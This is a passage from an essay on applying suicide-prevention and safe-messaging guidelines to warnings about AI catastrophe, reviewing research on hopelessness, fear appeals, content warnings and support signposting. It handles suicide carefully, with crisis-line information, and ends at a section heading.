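Disagreements about how dangerous AI is matter less if authors take the comparison with suicide prevention more literally. A crisis line offers callers hope that the crisis will pass and that other people can help, but it doesn't promise that their debts will disappear or that their partner will come back. The closest equivalent for AI is to say that fear can ease even while the danger remains. A sceptic and someone who expects extinction could both say that truthfully. There is much less evidence for this than for the claim that suicidal crises pass, so authors should say that some people have recovered from severe fear of AI, without promising that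 most do.

The Jed Foundation's *How to Cope When You're Feeling Hopeless About the World* suggests ways of coping that include resting, leaning on a community, and drawing strength from elders who survived hard times. The advice about elders transfers badly to people who fear extinction, because nobody would survive it.

### Which rules carry over

The table sorts the main rules by how each one protects people and whether it could protect them in the same way in AI catastrophe content that doesn't mention suicide.

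| Rule for suicide reporting | Verdict for AI warnings | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with facts and avoid repeating myths | Carries over | People tend to remember the myth and forget the correction, probably on any subject |
| Check statistics and don't exaggerate them | Carries over | Exaggeration frightens people more than the facts warrant |
| Protect interviewees' private details | Carries over | People may not foresee what wide publicity will do to them |
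| Support the people who write the stories | Carries over | Authors spend longer with distressing material than readers do |
| Don't use "suicide" as a figure of speech | Carries over | Casual use may dull people to the seriousness of suicide |
| Don't present the outcome as inevitable | Carries over if changed | Certainty may cause hopelessness, but some authors sincerely expect the worst; they can state their confidence and conditions exactly |
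| Avoid sensational headlines | Carries over if changed | Many people see only the headline; it can mention extinction but shouldn't claim more than the article does |
| Tell stories of people who coped | Carries over if changed | Readers may identify with the person, but the story has to be about living with fear, because the danger hasn't gone |
| Say where to find help | Carries over if changed | A crisis line suits someone who is suicidal; other frightened readers may need a different kind of support |
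| Keep the story off the front page and don't repeat it | Carries over if changed | Less exposure means less imitation, but a warning needs an audience; authors can still avoid repeating it when they have nothing new to add |
| Take special care with celebrities | Does not apply | A celebrity's death can look like an endorsement of suicide, but a forecast contains no act to endorse |
| Leave out the method, the location and images of the scene | Does not apply | These details help people copy a suicide, and nobody can copy an extinction |
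| Leave out the contents of notes | Does not apply | They can romanticise a death and encourage identification with the person who died |
| Don't give a single cause | Does not apply | People in a similar situation may identify with the person who died, but a forecast has no individual death to explain |

The rules on suicide methods and celebrity suicides have the best evidence from counts of deaths, but neither applies to warnings of AI catastrophe. Most of the rules that apply unchanged are ordinary good practice, which an author could adopt without comparing the warnings to suicide reporting. Among the rules that need changing, the one on telling stories of people who coped has the best evidence, because randomised trials support it. Such stories could help frightened readers in a similar way.

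Coverage of a famous or well-placed speaker does call for some care, to help readers judge the warning, whether or not that calms them. Marcus complains that the media rarely separate what Coxon was in a position to know, such as what his colleagues believe, from what lies outside his expertise.

### When an author writes about suicide as a response to AI

Occasionally an author treats suicide as a response to AI doom, perhaps by calling it reasonable if everyone is going to die anyway. All the original rules then apply, including those the table sets aside, because the text now describes something a reader can do. The readers most likely to identify with the author are those who share the same fear, and some of them may already be in crisis. Calling the passage a thought experiment doesn't change what such a reader takes from it.

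The WHO advises against presenting suicide as a solution to problems or a common reaction to events, and an author can follow that advice without changing their forecast. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 90% can publish that number and every argument for it but leave out the passage about suicide. The passage is also poorly reasoned, because suicidal crises often pass, death is permanent, and the forecast may be wrong. Even if the forecast is correct, the remaining years still have value, as Zvi's defence of normal life implies.

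Authors don't have to avoid writing about suicide. The WHO considers it a myth that talking about suicide encourages it, and says that open conversation can give a person other options or time to reconsider. An author who has had suicidal thoughts about AI could write about what helped, leave out any method, and avoid naming AI as the only cause. The WHO also recommends thinking through the personal consequences of publishing such details. Someone who is having suicidal thoughts now should talk to a person they trust or a crisis service before writing anything for the public. If a post suggests that its author is in danger, readers should respond to the person before arguing about the forecast.

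The same care applies to speculative scenarios. Hamiel mentions and rejects a theory that a powerful AI could persuade people to kill themselves. An author who takes the theory seriously can say that AI might manipulate people into harming themselves without describing how.

Metaphors are the easiest thing to fix. Soares calls the competition to build superintelligence a "reckless suicide race". The WHO discourages using "suicide" as a metaphor, such as in "political suicide". "Reckless race" would make the same point.

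Any article that discusses suicide in connection with AI should also list where to find help, ideally near the beginning. In the United States, for example, people can call or text 988 at any hour to reach the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, even if they are still unsure what they think about AI.

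## Avoiding hopelessness without changing the forecast

An author who puts the chance of extinction at 70% can add that governments could still lower it, or that nothing anyone does will matter. The forecast is the same either way, but the second statement adds a hopelessness cue. An author following suicide-prevention guidelines would remove the cue for the reader's sake. Research on frightening messages suggests another reason to remove it, which is that people who think a danger is unavoidable may stop listening instead of acting. Both reasons have some evidence, but less than their supporters often assume.

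### How well hopelessness predicts suicide

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed the Beck Hopelessness Scale, a questionnaire that scores people from 0 to 20 on how bleak they expect their future to be. *Hopelessness and eventual suicide* (1985) reports on 207 patients whom Beck's team followed after they were hospitalized for suicidal thoughts. Over the next 5 to 10 years, 14 of them died by suicide. Of everything the researchers recorded at admission, only the hopelessness score and a question about pessimism on a depression questionnaire predicted these deaths. Of the patients who died, 91% had a hopelessness score of 10 or more, apparently 10 of the 11 whose scores the researchers had.

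*Relationship between hopelessness and ultimate suicide* repeated the test in 1990 with 1,958 outpatients. Of the 17 who died by suicide, 16 had scored 9 or more, and patients with scores that high were 11 times as likely to die by suicide as the rest. But based on these figures, about 1,160 outpatients scored 9 or more, and nearly 99% of them did not die by suicide during the study.

Later research found a weaker connection. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years and found that no type of risk factor predicted suicidal thoughts or behaviour much better than chance. In a 2018 meta-analysis of depression and hopelessness, hopelessness roughly doubled the odds of later suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and death by suicide, and it was the strongest predictor of death that the researchers examined. But about 13 in 100,000 Americans die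 by suicide in a year, so doubling the odds raises the risk to only about 26 in 100,000. The true effect may be smaller, because studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature.

Hopelessness also seems to be more closely related to thinking about suicide than to acting on those thoughts. Qiu, Klonsky and Klein, in *Hopelessness predicts suicide ideation but not attempts*, followed 142 depressed patients for 10 years. Patients who reported suicidal thoughts or attempts were more hopeless than those who reported neither, but those who had attempted suicide differed little in hopelessness from those who had only thought about it. *Predicting six month follow‐up of suicidal thoughts and attempts among youth* studied 652 young people with anxiety who had come to an emergency department. Hopelessness was associated with later suicidal thoughts but not attempts, while the severity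 of depression was associated with both. However, *Clinical predictors of suicidal ideation, suicide attempts and suicide death*, a review of research on people with depression, found that hopelessness predicted attempts too, though less reliably than thoughts.

These studies can't show what happens when a message makes somebody more hopeless. Most of them treated hopelessness as a stable trait, measured it once and looked at outcomes years later. Beck's questionnaire also measures hopelessness about a person's own future, and someone can expect AI to destroy the world by 2040 and still look forward to next summer. The research is a good reason to take hopelessness seriously, since suicidal thoughts are painful and worrying even when no attempt follows, but it doesn't show that a fatalistic article endangers anyone's life.

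### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Hopelessness could also defeat the purpose of a warning. The communication researcher Kim Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, explains how, using a theory called the extended parallel process model. Witte had proposed the theory in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* to explain why frightening messages persuade people in some studies and backfire in others. According to the model, a person who receives a warning goes through these steps:

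1. The person judges the threat, which means both how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing.
2. If the threat seems serious, the person judges the recommended response. They consider whether it works ("response efficacy") and whether they are able to carry it out ("self-efficacy"). If the message says nothing about this, they rely on what they already believe.
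3. As long as efficacy seems greater than the threat, the person tries to control the danger. Somebody worried about skin cancer, for example, starts wearing sunscreen.
4. Once the threat seems greater than efficacy, the person tries to control the fear instead. They avoid the subject, tell themselves that the message exaggerates, or decide that its author is manipulating them.

Threat therefore determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines what kind of response they have. Witte calls the point where threat overtakes efficacy the "critical point". Somebody with moderate confidence in a remedy may cope with increasingly alarming news for a while, then give up, even though the remedy is no less effective than before.

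Witte also turned the model into a score, perceived efficacy minus perceived threat. In a made-up example about AIDS, two people each answer four questions about efficacy and four about threat, using scales from 1 to 7.

| | Threat answers | Efficacy answers | Efficacy minus threat | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 + 5 + 7 + 4 = 22 | 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7 | −15 | Avoids the subject or resents the message |
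| Second person | 6 + 5 + 7 + 4 = 22 | 6 + 5 + 7 + 5 = 23 | +1 | Takes precautions |

Both people feel equally threatened. Bringing the first person up to +1 by reassurance alone would require lowering their threat total from 22 to 6, when the minimum is 4. If the danger is serious, that would mean misleading them. Raising efficacy gets the same result without lowering the threat total, so the model is attractive to anyone with a bleak forecast.

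The score is less exact than it looks. In her studies, Witte first rescaled the answers so that zero marked the group's average balance, with about half of the participants on each side. Zero therefore can't be a fixed psychological tipping point. In the first of two small studies, 40 students read a message about preventing AIDS. Those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms afterwards, but the difference in their intentions to use them could be due to chance. Witte describes both studies as illustrations rather than rigorous tests.

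Witte's example of reassurance gone wrong is from after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, when European authorities tried to convince people that their own countries' reactors were safe. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. The authorities had talked about the threat, but people were more interested in efficacy.

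The model fits a personal health risk better than a political one. Witte lists angry protests by people who live next to a reactor as a way of controlling fear. But if only governments can stop a dangerous AI project, protest is one of the few ways an ordinary person can control the danger. A researcher who counted protest as a failure to cope would misread a campaign that was working as intended.

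### What experiments with frightening messages found

A "fear appeal" is a message that describes a danger in order to get people to take precautions. Researchers have argued for decades about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that institutions disagree too, with the CDC favouring them and the Drug Free Action Alliance considering them ineffective.

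*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons covering 19,736 participants. Frightening messages shifted people's intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with milder messages or none. The shift was 0.35 when the message said the recommended response works, and 0.18 when it left this out. Telling people they could carry out the response made no clear difference.

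Bigsby and Albarracín also summarise two earlier meta-analyses. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) found an effect of 0.43 for very frightening messages that included a statement about efficacy, compared with less frightening messages. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were more sceptical of fear appeals, finding no clear overall effect across eight comparisons that measured behaviour. But across six comparisons, very frightening messages did 0.31 standard deviations better when both kinds of efficacy were high than when either was low. Neither meta-analysis gives an author a reason to leave out efficacy information.

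Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Most ask people what they intend to do, which is easier than finding out what they did. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw one without the frightening content.

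In the studies Bigsby and Albarracín collected, telling people that a response works helped, while telling them that they were able to carry it out added little. In the CDC's terms, the first kind of information addresses hopelessness and the second addresses helplessness. This result would help people who warn about AI, since they can argue that a treaty would work but can't honestly tell a reader that stopping superintelligence is easy. But it may not carry over to AI, because people who hear that a vaccine works can go and get it, whereas a reader who hears that a treaty would work can't sign one. Also, only one of the studies varied information about people's abilities separately from information about whether the response works, so the result doesn't show that helplessness is unimportant.

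Three other results should make authors cautious:

- About 80% of the messages concerned health. In the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, the effect was only 0.06.
- Some messages cast doubt on the recommended response, which is the closest these studies come to a hopelessness cue. They did not clearly do worse than messages that said nothing about whether the response works. Only 17 comparisons tested this.
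- The outcome was whether people followed the advice. A message could succeed by that standard and still leave its readers miserable.

Climate change is a closer match for AI than tetanus, because nobody can solve it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 ways of motivating people in 63 countries. According to *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a companion paper with 51,224 participants, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the 11 or to a passage from a literary text, then asked about their beliefs and the policies they supported. Participants could also get real trees planted by doing an optional and deliberately tedious task, which involved searching through numbers for particular combinations.

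One of the 11 messages gave people facts about the effects of climate change in a gloomy style, and it increased their willingness to share information about the subject more than any other. But none of the 11 got people to do more of the tree-planting task. The task takes more patience than sharing, which takes one click, so a campaigner who judges a gloomy message by how far it spreads may overestimate what it gets people to do. The task is an odd substitute for political action, though, because someone who wouldn't sort numbers to get a tree planted might still write to a politician.

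*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages about AI itself on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that, because people avoid thinking about death, a line as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may attract attention but then lead most people to dismiss it. Witte's model predicts a similar response when a threat is presented without a remedy.

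An author wording an extinction warning needs to know whether it would do better with a remedy attached, and a comparison between subjects can't show that. How well a message mobilises people also doesn't show how hopeless it makes them feel. The researchers, some of whom work for campaigning organisations, note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories about AI and suicide appeared in August 2025. Campaigners who tried to persuade people with such stories would be relying on the kind of story that safe messaging guidelines are most careful about.

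### How readers reacted to bleak posts

In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post widely known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI, and that people should aim to help it die with more dignity, by which he meant improving its chance of survival, however small. He proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling a tiny chance counts for about as much whether it starts at one in a thousand or one in a million. This gave readers a reason to keep working, although the post's title suggested they had already lost.

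Readers disagreed about whether the post helped. One said that it would make them neither happier nor more productive, and that seeing so many people approve of it made them feel as if they were going crazy. Another said it had convinced them that nobody knew what to do, so they planned to try to solve alignment themselves, setting aside four days to start. Somebody replied that the post would probably demotivate other people and harm some of them psychologically, but that Yudkowsky had still been right to express his beliefs honestly. Another reader had also concluded that the problem couldn't be left to experts.

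Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection. He accepted that some people might react badly to overhearing such a conversation, but thought humanity would be closer to surviving if people could talk plainly. His supporters added that he was correcting two bad habits among people who work on AI risk: saying false things for strategic reasons, and making optimistic assumptions because the alternative seemed hopeless.

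Witte's model is one way to explain the split. A reader with technical training may think "I could work on this", while a reader without it may see the same threat but nothing they can do about it. In a separate discussion, a reader with a computer science degree who wanted to help with communication and politics said that a fixed 99% chance of death made them want to make peace with dying rather than act. They could accept bad odds, but they needed to believe that the right policies could change them. Comments are a poor sample, however, because a reader who gave up after the first paragraph is unlikely to have left one.

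In the similar argument over tcelferact's proposal, one person who put truth first said their community valued knowing the truth more than staying motivated. That principle is often a reason to avoid hopelessness cues too, since "it's over" contradicts a forecast of a 70% chance of catastrophe.

Forlini made the best-known complaint of this kind, arguing that Jacob Coxon's widely read thread was more likely to create anxiety than change. Coxon did not name a project to shut down, a new law or an executive who should resign, and he published no emails or specific examples of recklessness. The journalist Taylor Lorenz likewise said he was "fomenting fear" without proof.

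Internal emails would have made Coxon's accusation easier to check, but if they supported it, they might have frightened readers more. Only a proposal would have given readers a way to respond. Coxon did call for a coordinated slowdown, but he didn't say how an ordinary reader could help bring one about.

### Rewriting a fatalistic warning

The following warning is invented, but its wording is typical of short posts about AI.

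> I put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2040 at 70%. It's over. The companies will never stop, no government will act, and nothing you do can change that. Everyone who understands this technology knows it.

Suppose that the author, when asked, turns out to have more detailed views. They think that an enforced international halt to training more powerful AI would reduce the danger a lot, but that governments probably won't agree to one. The author could then write:

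> I think there is a 70% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040, mainly because I expect the companies to keep racing and governments to act too late. This is my own estimate, and some people who work on AI would put it much lower. If governments agreed to halt the training of more powerful AI, and enforced it, I would put the chance at 20%. I think there is only a 10% chance that they will do this, but public pressure could make it more likely. One letter to your representative will probably change nothing, but it is among the few things most of us can do.

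The stated probability is still 70%. It is also consistent with the new figures. If there is a 10% chance of a halt, and a 20% chance of extinction with one, then the chance of extinction without a halt, x, has to satisfy:

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × x = 0.70

This gives x ≈ 0.76, so the author believes a halt would lower the chance of extinction from about 76% to 20%. The original post gave only the overall probability, which doesn't show how much the outcome depends on what people do. The author can add this information without becoming any more optimistic.

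The table sorts the edits, along with some tempting ones that the author should reject.

| Edit | What it does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "It's over" | Removes false certainty | A 70% chance of extinction leaves a 30% chance that it doesn't happen |
| Change "will never stop" and "no government will act" to what the author expects | Removes false certainty | The author thinks there is a 10% chance of a halt |
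| Replace "Everyone who understands this technology knows it" | Removes false certainty | Experts disagree |
| Say how much a halt would help | Adds a real option | It gives readers something to support, with the author's estimate of whether it would work |
| Mention a letter and its poor odds | Adds a real option | Most readers can write one, and the author doesn't oversell it |
| Change "70%" to "a real chance" | Would mislead | A reader could take it to mean 5% |
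| Add "but together we will stop this" | Would mislead | The author thinks that a halt is unlikely |
| Add "the best minds are working on it" | Would mislead | It may be true, but it implies that the author finds it reassuring |
| Give the 20% and leave out the 70% | Would mislead | Readers would mistake the result of an unlikely policy for the forecast |

Restating a forecast as the chance of avoiding catastrophe can change its meaning. "There is a 30% chance that AI won't kill everyone by 2040" is equivalent to a 70% chance that it will, and does no harm when given alongside the original forecast. "We have a 30% chance of a good future" is a different claim, because AI could do terrible damage without killing everyone, or could kill everyone in 2041.

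The new version is about three times as long, and a shorter post may reach more people. An author with little room could keep only the original forecast and the sentence about a halt. The rewrite is also not guaranteed to protect anyone. A 70% chance of death by 2040 is frightening however carefully it is worded, and the fear-appeal studies suggest only that the added sentences might make some readers more likely to act.

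### When the author thinks that nothing will help

Some authors would make the same forecast with or without a treaty. They can't honestly add the sentence about a halt, and they shouldn't invent an option to make readers feel better. They can still write "I know of nothing that would work" instead of "nothing can work". The second statement covers every plan anybody might think of, and few authors can have good grounds for it.

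In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby is deeply pessimistic and rejects comforting falsehoods, but doesn't claim that nothing can help. Ruby compares the situation to having a terminally ill relative for whom no treatment is known to work, except that everyone has the illness. Ruby sees taking hope from the thought that "there's a chance" as a way of looking away from the situation. Yet Ruby also suggests that there may be a 3% or 5% chance of things going well, and describes continuing to work as "creating space for miracles".

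Ruby also describes two ways in which a forecast can become too bleak. People find uncertainty hard to bear, so they may be tempted to raise their estimate of the risk just to feel certain, and depression makes predictions more negative. An author who has been feeling desperate would benefit from asking someone in a better state to check the reasoning before publishing it. If the check doesn't change the estimate, the author can publish it with more confidence.

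The guide's advice on living with the forecast doesn't depend on making it more optimistic, so a fatalistic author can pass it on truthfully. The advice draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings while doing what they value. Ruby thinks that people can tolerate almost any emotion, and that grief about the world can exist alongside a good meal or an afternoon with a child. Ruby argues that people shouldn't throw away their remaining years, just as someone who lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire wouldn't burn the last $1,000.

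Not all of the guide suits a general audience. Ruby refuses to use distraction to avoid thinking about doom, and has chosen to think about it more than may be good for one person, partly because nearly everyone else thinks about it too little. A frightened 16-year-old who followed this example could end up worse off. Ruby recognises the danger of fixation, and recommends exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, to people who can't think about anything else.

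An author who thinks that nothing will help should also consider writing first for people who already work on the problem, and giving them the full reasoning as well as the conclusion. They are the readers most likely to find a mistake in the argument or a plan that the author missed. The usual defence of alarming the public is that alarm leads to action, but this author doesn't expect action to help. People may still want to know the truth or plan their lives around it, so the author has some reason to publish.

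## Content warnings before frightening material

An author might put a content warning before a frightening forecast, as is common with violent films and posts about self-harm. People often call these trigger warnings, especially when they are for people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), who can relive a trauma when something reminds them of it.

A content warning could help people avoid the material, prepare for it emotionally, or choose a better time for it, such as an afternoon with a friend instead of two in the morning. Researchers have repeatedly tested the first two effects, but there is very little evidence on the third.

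### What the experiments found

In *Trigger warning*, Bellet, Jones and McNally (2018) describe an early experiment typical of the research. They recruited 270 people online to read literary passages, including five graphic ones such as the murder scene in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. Before each graphic passage, about half, chosen at random, had to acknowledge a warning that it "contains disturbing content and may trigger an anxiety response", especially in people with a history of trauma. The rest saw a screen announcing the next passage. After each graphic passage, participants rated their anxiety from 0 to 100.

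The notice did not affect anxiety overall, but it increased anxiety among people who strongly believed that words can cause harm. Bellet and colleagues had excluded people with a history of trauma, the group that trigger warnings were first meant to help. Sanson et al. (2019), in *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful*, included such people in six experiments with 1,394 students and internet users. Participants read stories or watched films on subjects such as child abuse and a fatal car crash. Some first received a plain notice, such as "The following story contains violence and death". The notices had trivial effects on distress and intrusive thoughts, and the results were similar for people with a history of trauma.

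*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined 12 studies. The number of studies behind each result in the table comes from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. The effect sizes come from a version of the analysis released in January 2022, as summarised in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning, in standard deviations (confidence interval) |
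|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 (0.09 to 0.77) |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21) |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |

Only the first effect is clearly different from zero. An effect of 0.43 means that about two-thirds of people who saw a warning would be more anxious while they waited than the average person who saw none. The extra anxiety did not make the material easier to bear. The findings on avoidance were mixed, and some studies found that warnings attracted people. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* describes one study in which people choosing between articles were more likely to pick those with a warning.

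The studies behind these results focused on adults, mostly in Western countries, and usually measured reactions immediately, according to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a review by researchers who work on *#chatsafe*. Paton, Campbell and Le Gresley (2026) add in *Preliminary advice on the use of content warnings when communicating about suicide* that none of the studies concerned material about suicide. The experiments also provide little evidence about the third job, because participants who had agreed to read something in a single session couldn't put it off until later.

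### Whether people look anyway

*Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (Flinders University, 2025) describes a study of trigger warnings in daily life, in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. The university says that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning looked at the material anyway. *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025) reports that about 11% of those who saw a warning always avoided the material and more than a third always looked. The 90% therefore seems to include anyone who looked even once, and around half of the group must have looked at some things and skipped others.

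More than half of the young people said they looked at material with a content warning mainly out of curiosity. Those with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely than others to avoid it. A few skipped material because it felt overwhelming or did not suit their mood.

Social media platforms also blur some images until the user clicks. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2022), the first test of Instagram's version, found that 80% to 85% of participants uncovered a blurred image or said they wanted to. In *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024), many people who were shown a series of blurred images kept uncovering them. People with more severe depression were no more likely to leave the images covered.

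The most relevant survey for suicide prevention is *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, by Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026), which covered 5,294 people, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm. Asked about a blurred post with a general warning, 64% said they would be very likely to click on it and another 27% said likely. If the warning specifically mentioned self-harm, 36% said they would be more likely to click, 35% said less likely, and the rest said it would make no difference.

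The respondents were mostly young women who had volunteered, and they were predicting their own behaviour. But their answers suggest that an average effect near zero can result from two groups reacting in opposite ways. A specific warning might protect one vulnerable reader but draw another to the material, and an author can't know which of them will see it.

### What a notice should say

*Beyond the blur* (Simister, 2024) found that people were less likely to uncover an image when the screen covering it included a description. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) found that a detailed description made people more anxious than a screen without one, but a brief description did not.

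Vague warnings may also cause delayed harm. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which 143 healthy adults watched a 12-minute film containing physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. One group first read a detailed warning about the violence and the reactions it might cause, another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw a standard age notice. Anxiety was similar in all three groups. Over the next three days, people who had read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had read the detailed one. The group that saw only an age notice had no such increase. The researchers' own paper, *How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026), recommends naming both the content and the likely emotional reactions.

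The groups averaged fewer than 50 people, so the result needs repeating. Together with the research on blurred images, it favours a short notice that names the subject. Suicide-prevention experts haven't fully adopted this advice. In *Guidance on Trigger Warnings for Suicide and Emotionally Charged Content*, written for the International Association for Suicide Prevention, Reidenberg and Niederkrotenthaler accept that warnings have not been shown to protect anyone, but offer guidance because audiences expect them. Their sample wording for the media says only that some of the content "may be upsetting and difficult to watch", much like the vague warning in the experiment. Their more useful advice is to put more care into the material than into the warning.

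A notice can also include instructions for coping. In *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025), people felt less distressed by unpleasant images when the screen told them to distract themselves or to think about the image differently. In the first of the two studies, the researchers trained them to do this beforehand. This is the best evidence that a notice can help people prepare, but it would be hard to apply to an argument about AI. Readers can't follow an argument while distracting themselves from it. An author who believes a forecast can't honestly tell them to think of it as fiction, but could remind them that it is one person's estimate.

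### When the notice gives away the news

A content warning above an article's first paragraph comes too late if the headline already makes the frightening claim. TIME headlined Booth's (2026) interview with Jacob Coxon "He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic ...", which readers could see in a list of stories before opening the article.

A specific notice on a short post can also give away most of what the post says. Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe, quoted in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), is only 18 words long, and a notice such as "This post says that AI could cause human extinction" would tell readers most of it. A vague notice would hide the claim, but it would arouse curiosity and might leave people worse off. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) attributes that week's "online panic"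 to millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of extinction, which an accurate notice would also have told them.

Longer formats give a notice more to do, because they contain disturbing material beyond the basic claim.

| Format | What people know before the notice | What a notice could still do | Suggested practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed post | Usually the whole claim | Very little | Leave out the notice and word the first line carefully |
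| Long essay | The main claim, from the title | Help readers skip a passage or save the essay for later | Say which section is disturbing and whether the argument depends on it |
| Documentary | The subject, from the title or trailer | Help viewers decide when and with whom to watch | Put a notice in the listing as well as at the start |
| School lesson | Often nothing | Tell students what is coming, though they can't leave freely | Tell them beforehand and offer another task |

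An essay's notice might read: "This essay argues that AI will probably cause human extinction. Section 3 describes how people might die, and you can follow the argument without it." Anyone who has read the title already knows the forecast, but the notice lets them choose whether to read Section 3.

A content warning for a documentary works better in the listing than on the screen, because people have already settled down to watch by the time the film starts. The advisories for "The Day After" reached families early enough for them to make plans. Some people who post online worry that a warning will put their audience off. *Fewer Views If They Have TW* (2025), a study based on interviews with 15 social media users, seems to take its title from someone with this worry. Research on how often people view material despite a warning suggests that the loss of viewers would usually be small.

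A school lesson is the hardest case because attendance is compulsory. Students who have to stay can't use a warning to avoid the material, and it may only give them time to dread it. A teacher who wants to offer a real choice needs an alternative task that students can take without explaining why in front of the class. Reidenberg and Niederkrotenthaler advise speakers to give a warning immediately before the material, but a student who wants to talk to a parent first needs at least a day's notice. That could also prolong the student's anxiety, and researchers don't appear to have compared the two timings.

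*Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes a 2017 study by Kimble, Koide and Flack in which 123 undergraduates read a passage about physical and sexual assault. Their distress was highest just after reading and lower 2 and 14 days later, whichever kind of warning they had seen. Students who probably had PTSD were more distressed at all three points, perhaps because of their existing symptoms. A student who believes a forecast of extinction may stay afraid after the lesson ends, though, because the forecast is about their own future and not somebody else's assault.

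Teachers can also show concern without a content warning. Pratt, Jones and colleagues found that telling students the classroom was a safe space made them more willing to discuss controversial topics and made the teacher seem more caring. The statement also made the teacher seem more liberal and more supportive of censorship, which could be a disadvantage in a lesson about a disputed danger.

### Respecting the reader's choice

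Someone could accept all this evidence and still want notices, because people are entitled to know what they are about to read or watch, just as they are entitled to know what is in their food. Supporters see a notice as respecting adults' ability to choose, while critics think it coddles them. Paton and colleagues report a 2025 survey in which most participants with lived experience of suicide wanted content advice on media stories about it, and young people have told the *#chatsafe* researchers the same. Victoria Bridgland, who led the meta-analysis, still uses content warnings in her classes, but tells students that the warnings won't change how they feel about the material.

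This argument can hold even if most people look anyway. If one reader in ten uses the content warning to stay away, that reader benefits, while the others lose a few seconds and perhaps feel a little more anxious. But other evidence could count against the argument.

People may want warnings because they expect to feel better with them. Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, found that German students favoured trigger warnings but that their beliefs about the effects did not match the research well. A useful experiment would be to tell people what warnings do and then ask whether they still want them. If most changed their minds, their earlier preference would be a weak reason to add warnings.

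Warnings might also not make people feel any more respected. In the experiment with the violent film, all three groups felt highly respected, including the one that saw only an age notice. Setionago nevertheless takes this as a sign that people appreciate warnings.

The argument for notices would be weaker if they interfered with the choice they are supposed to protect, for example by making people curious about material they would rather have avoided. Notices could also change how authors write. Reidenberg and Niederkrotenthaler say that many people have seen warnings used as an excuse for sharing harmful material. If authors wrote more luridly about extinction whenever they added a notice, readers would be better off without the notice.

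### Warnings and age restrictions

A content warning lets readers decide whether to continue, while an age restriction excludes everyone below a certain age. A platform can use both. Instagram's *Updates to the Sensitive Content Control* describes a setting that let adults choose to see more or less sensitive material but did not let under-18s choose "More". Setting an age limit also takes judgement beyond listing what the material contains. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Makeup of Media Trigger Warnings Online*, found that countries such as the United States and Britain give the same film or game different age ratings even when its trigger warnings are the same.

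The research on warnings can't show whether an age restriction on AI catastrophe content would help. It does suggest that a warning is a poor substitute for one, since a curious 12-year-old will probably click through. Some of the people Marchant and colleagues interviewed wanted platforms to block sensitive material for younger users instead of blurring it, but they also said existing age limits were easy to get around. One had joined Instagram at 11. A restriction would be easier to justify for a film that graphically depicts mass death than for a news report that quotes a forecast, because a teenager could hear the forecast from a friend anyway.

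## Directing distressed readers to support

An author whose writing may frighten people can at least tell them where to find help, usually in a few lines at the start or end of the piece. Those lines help only if a distressed reader notices them, thinks they apply, gets in touch, reaches somebody and feels better afterwards. Researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly among people with suicidal thoughts, and many people never reach anyone.

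### From the notice to the call

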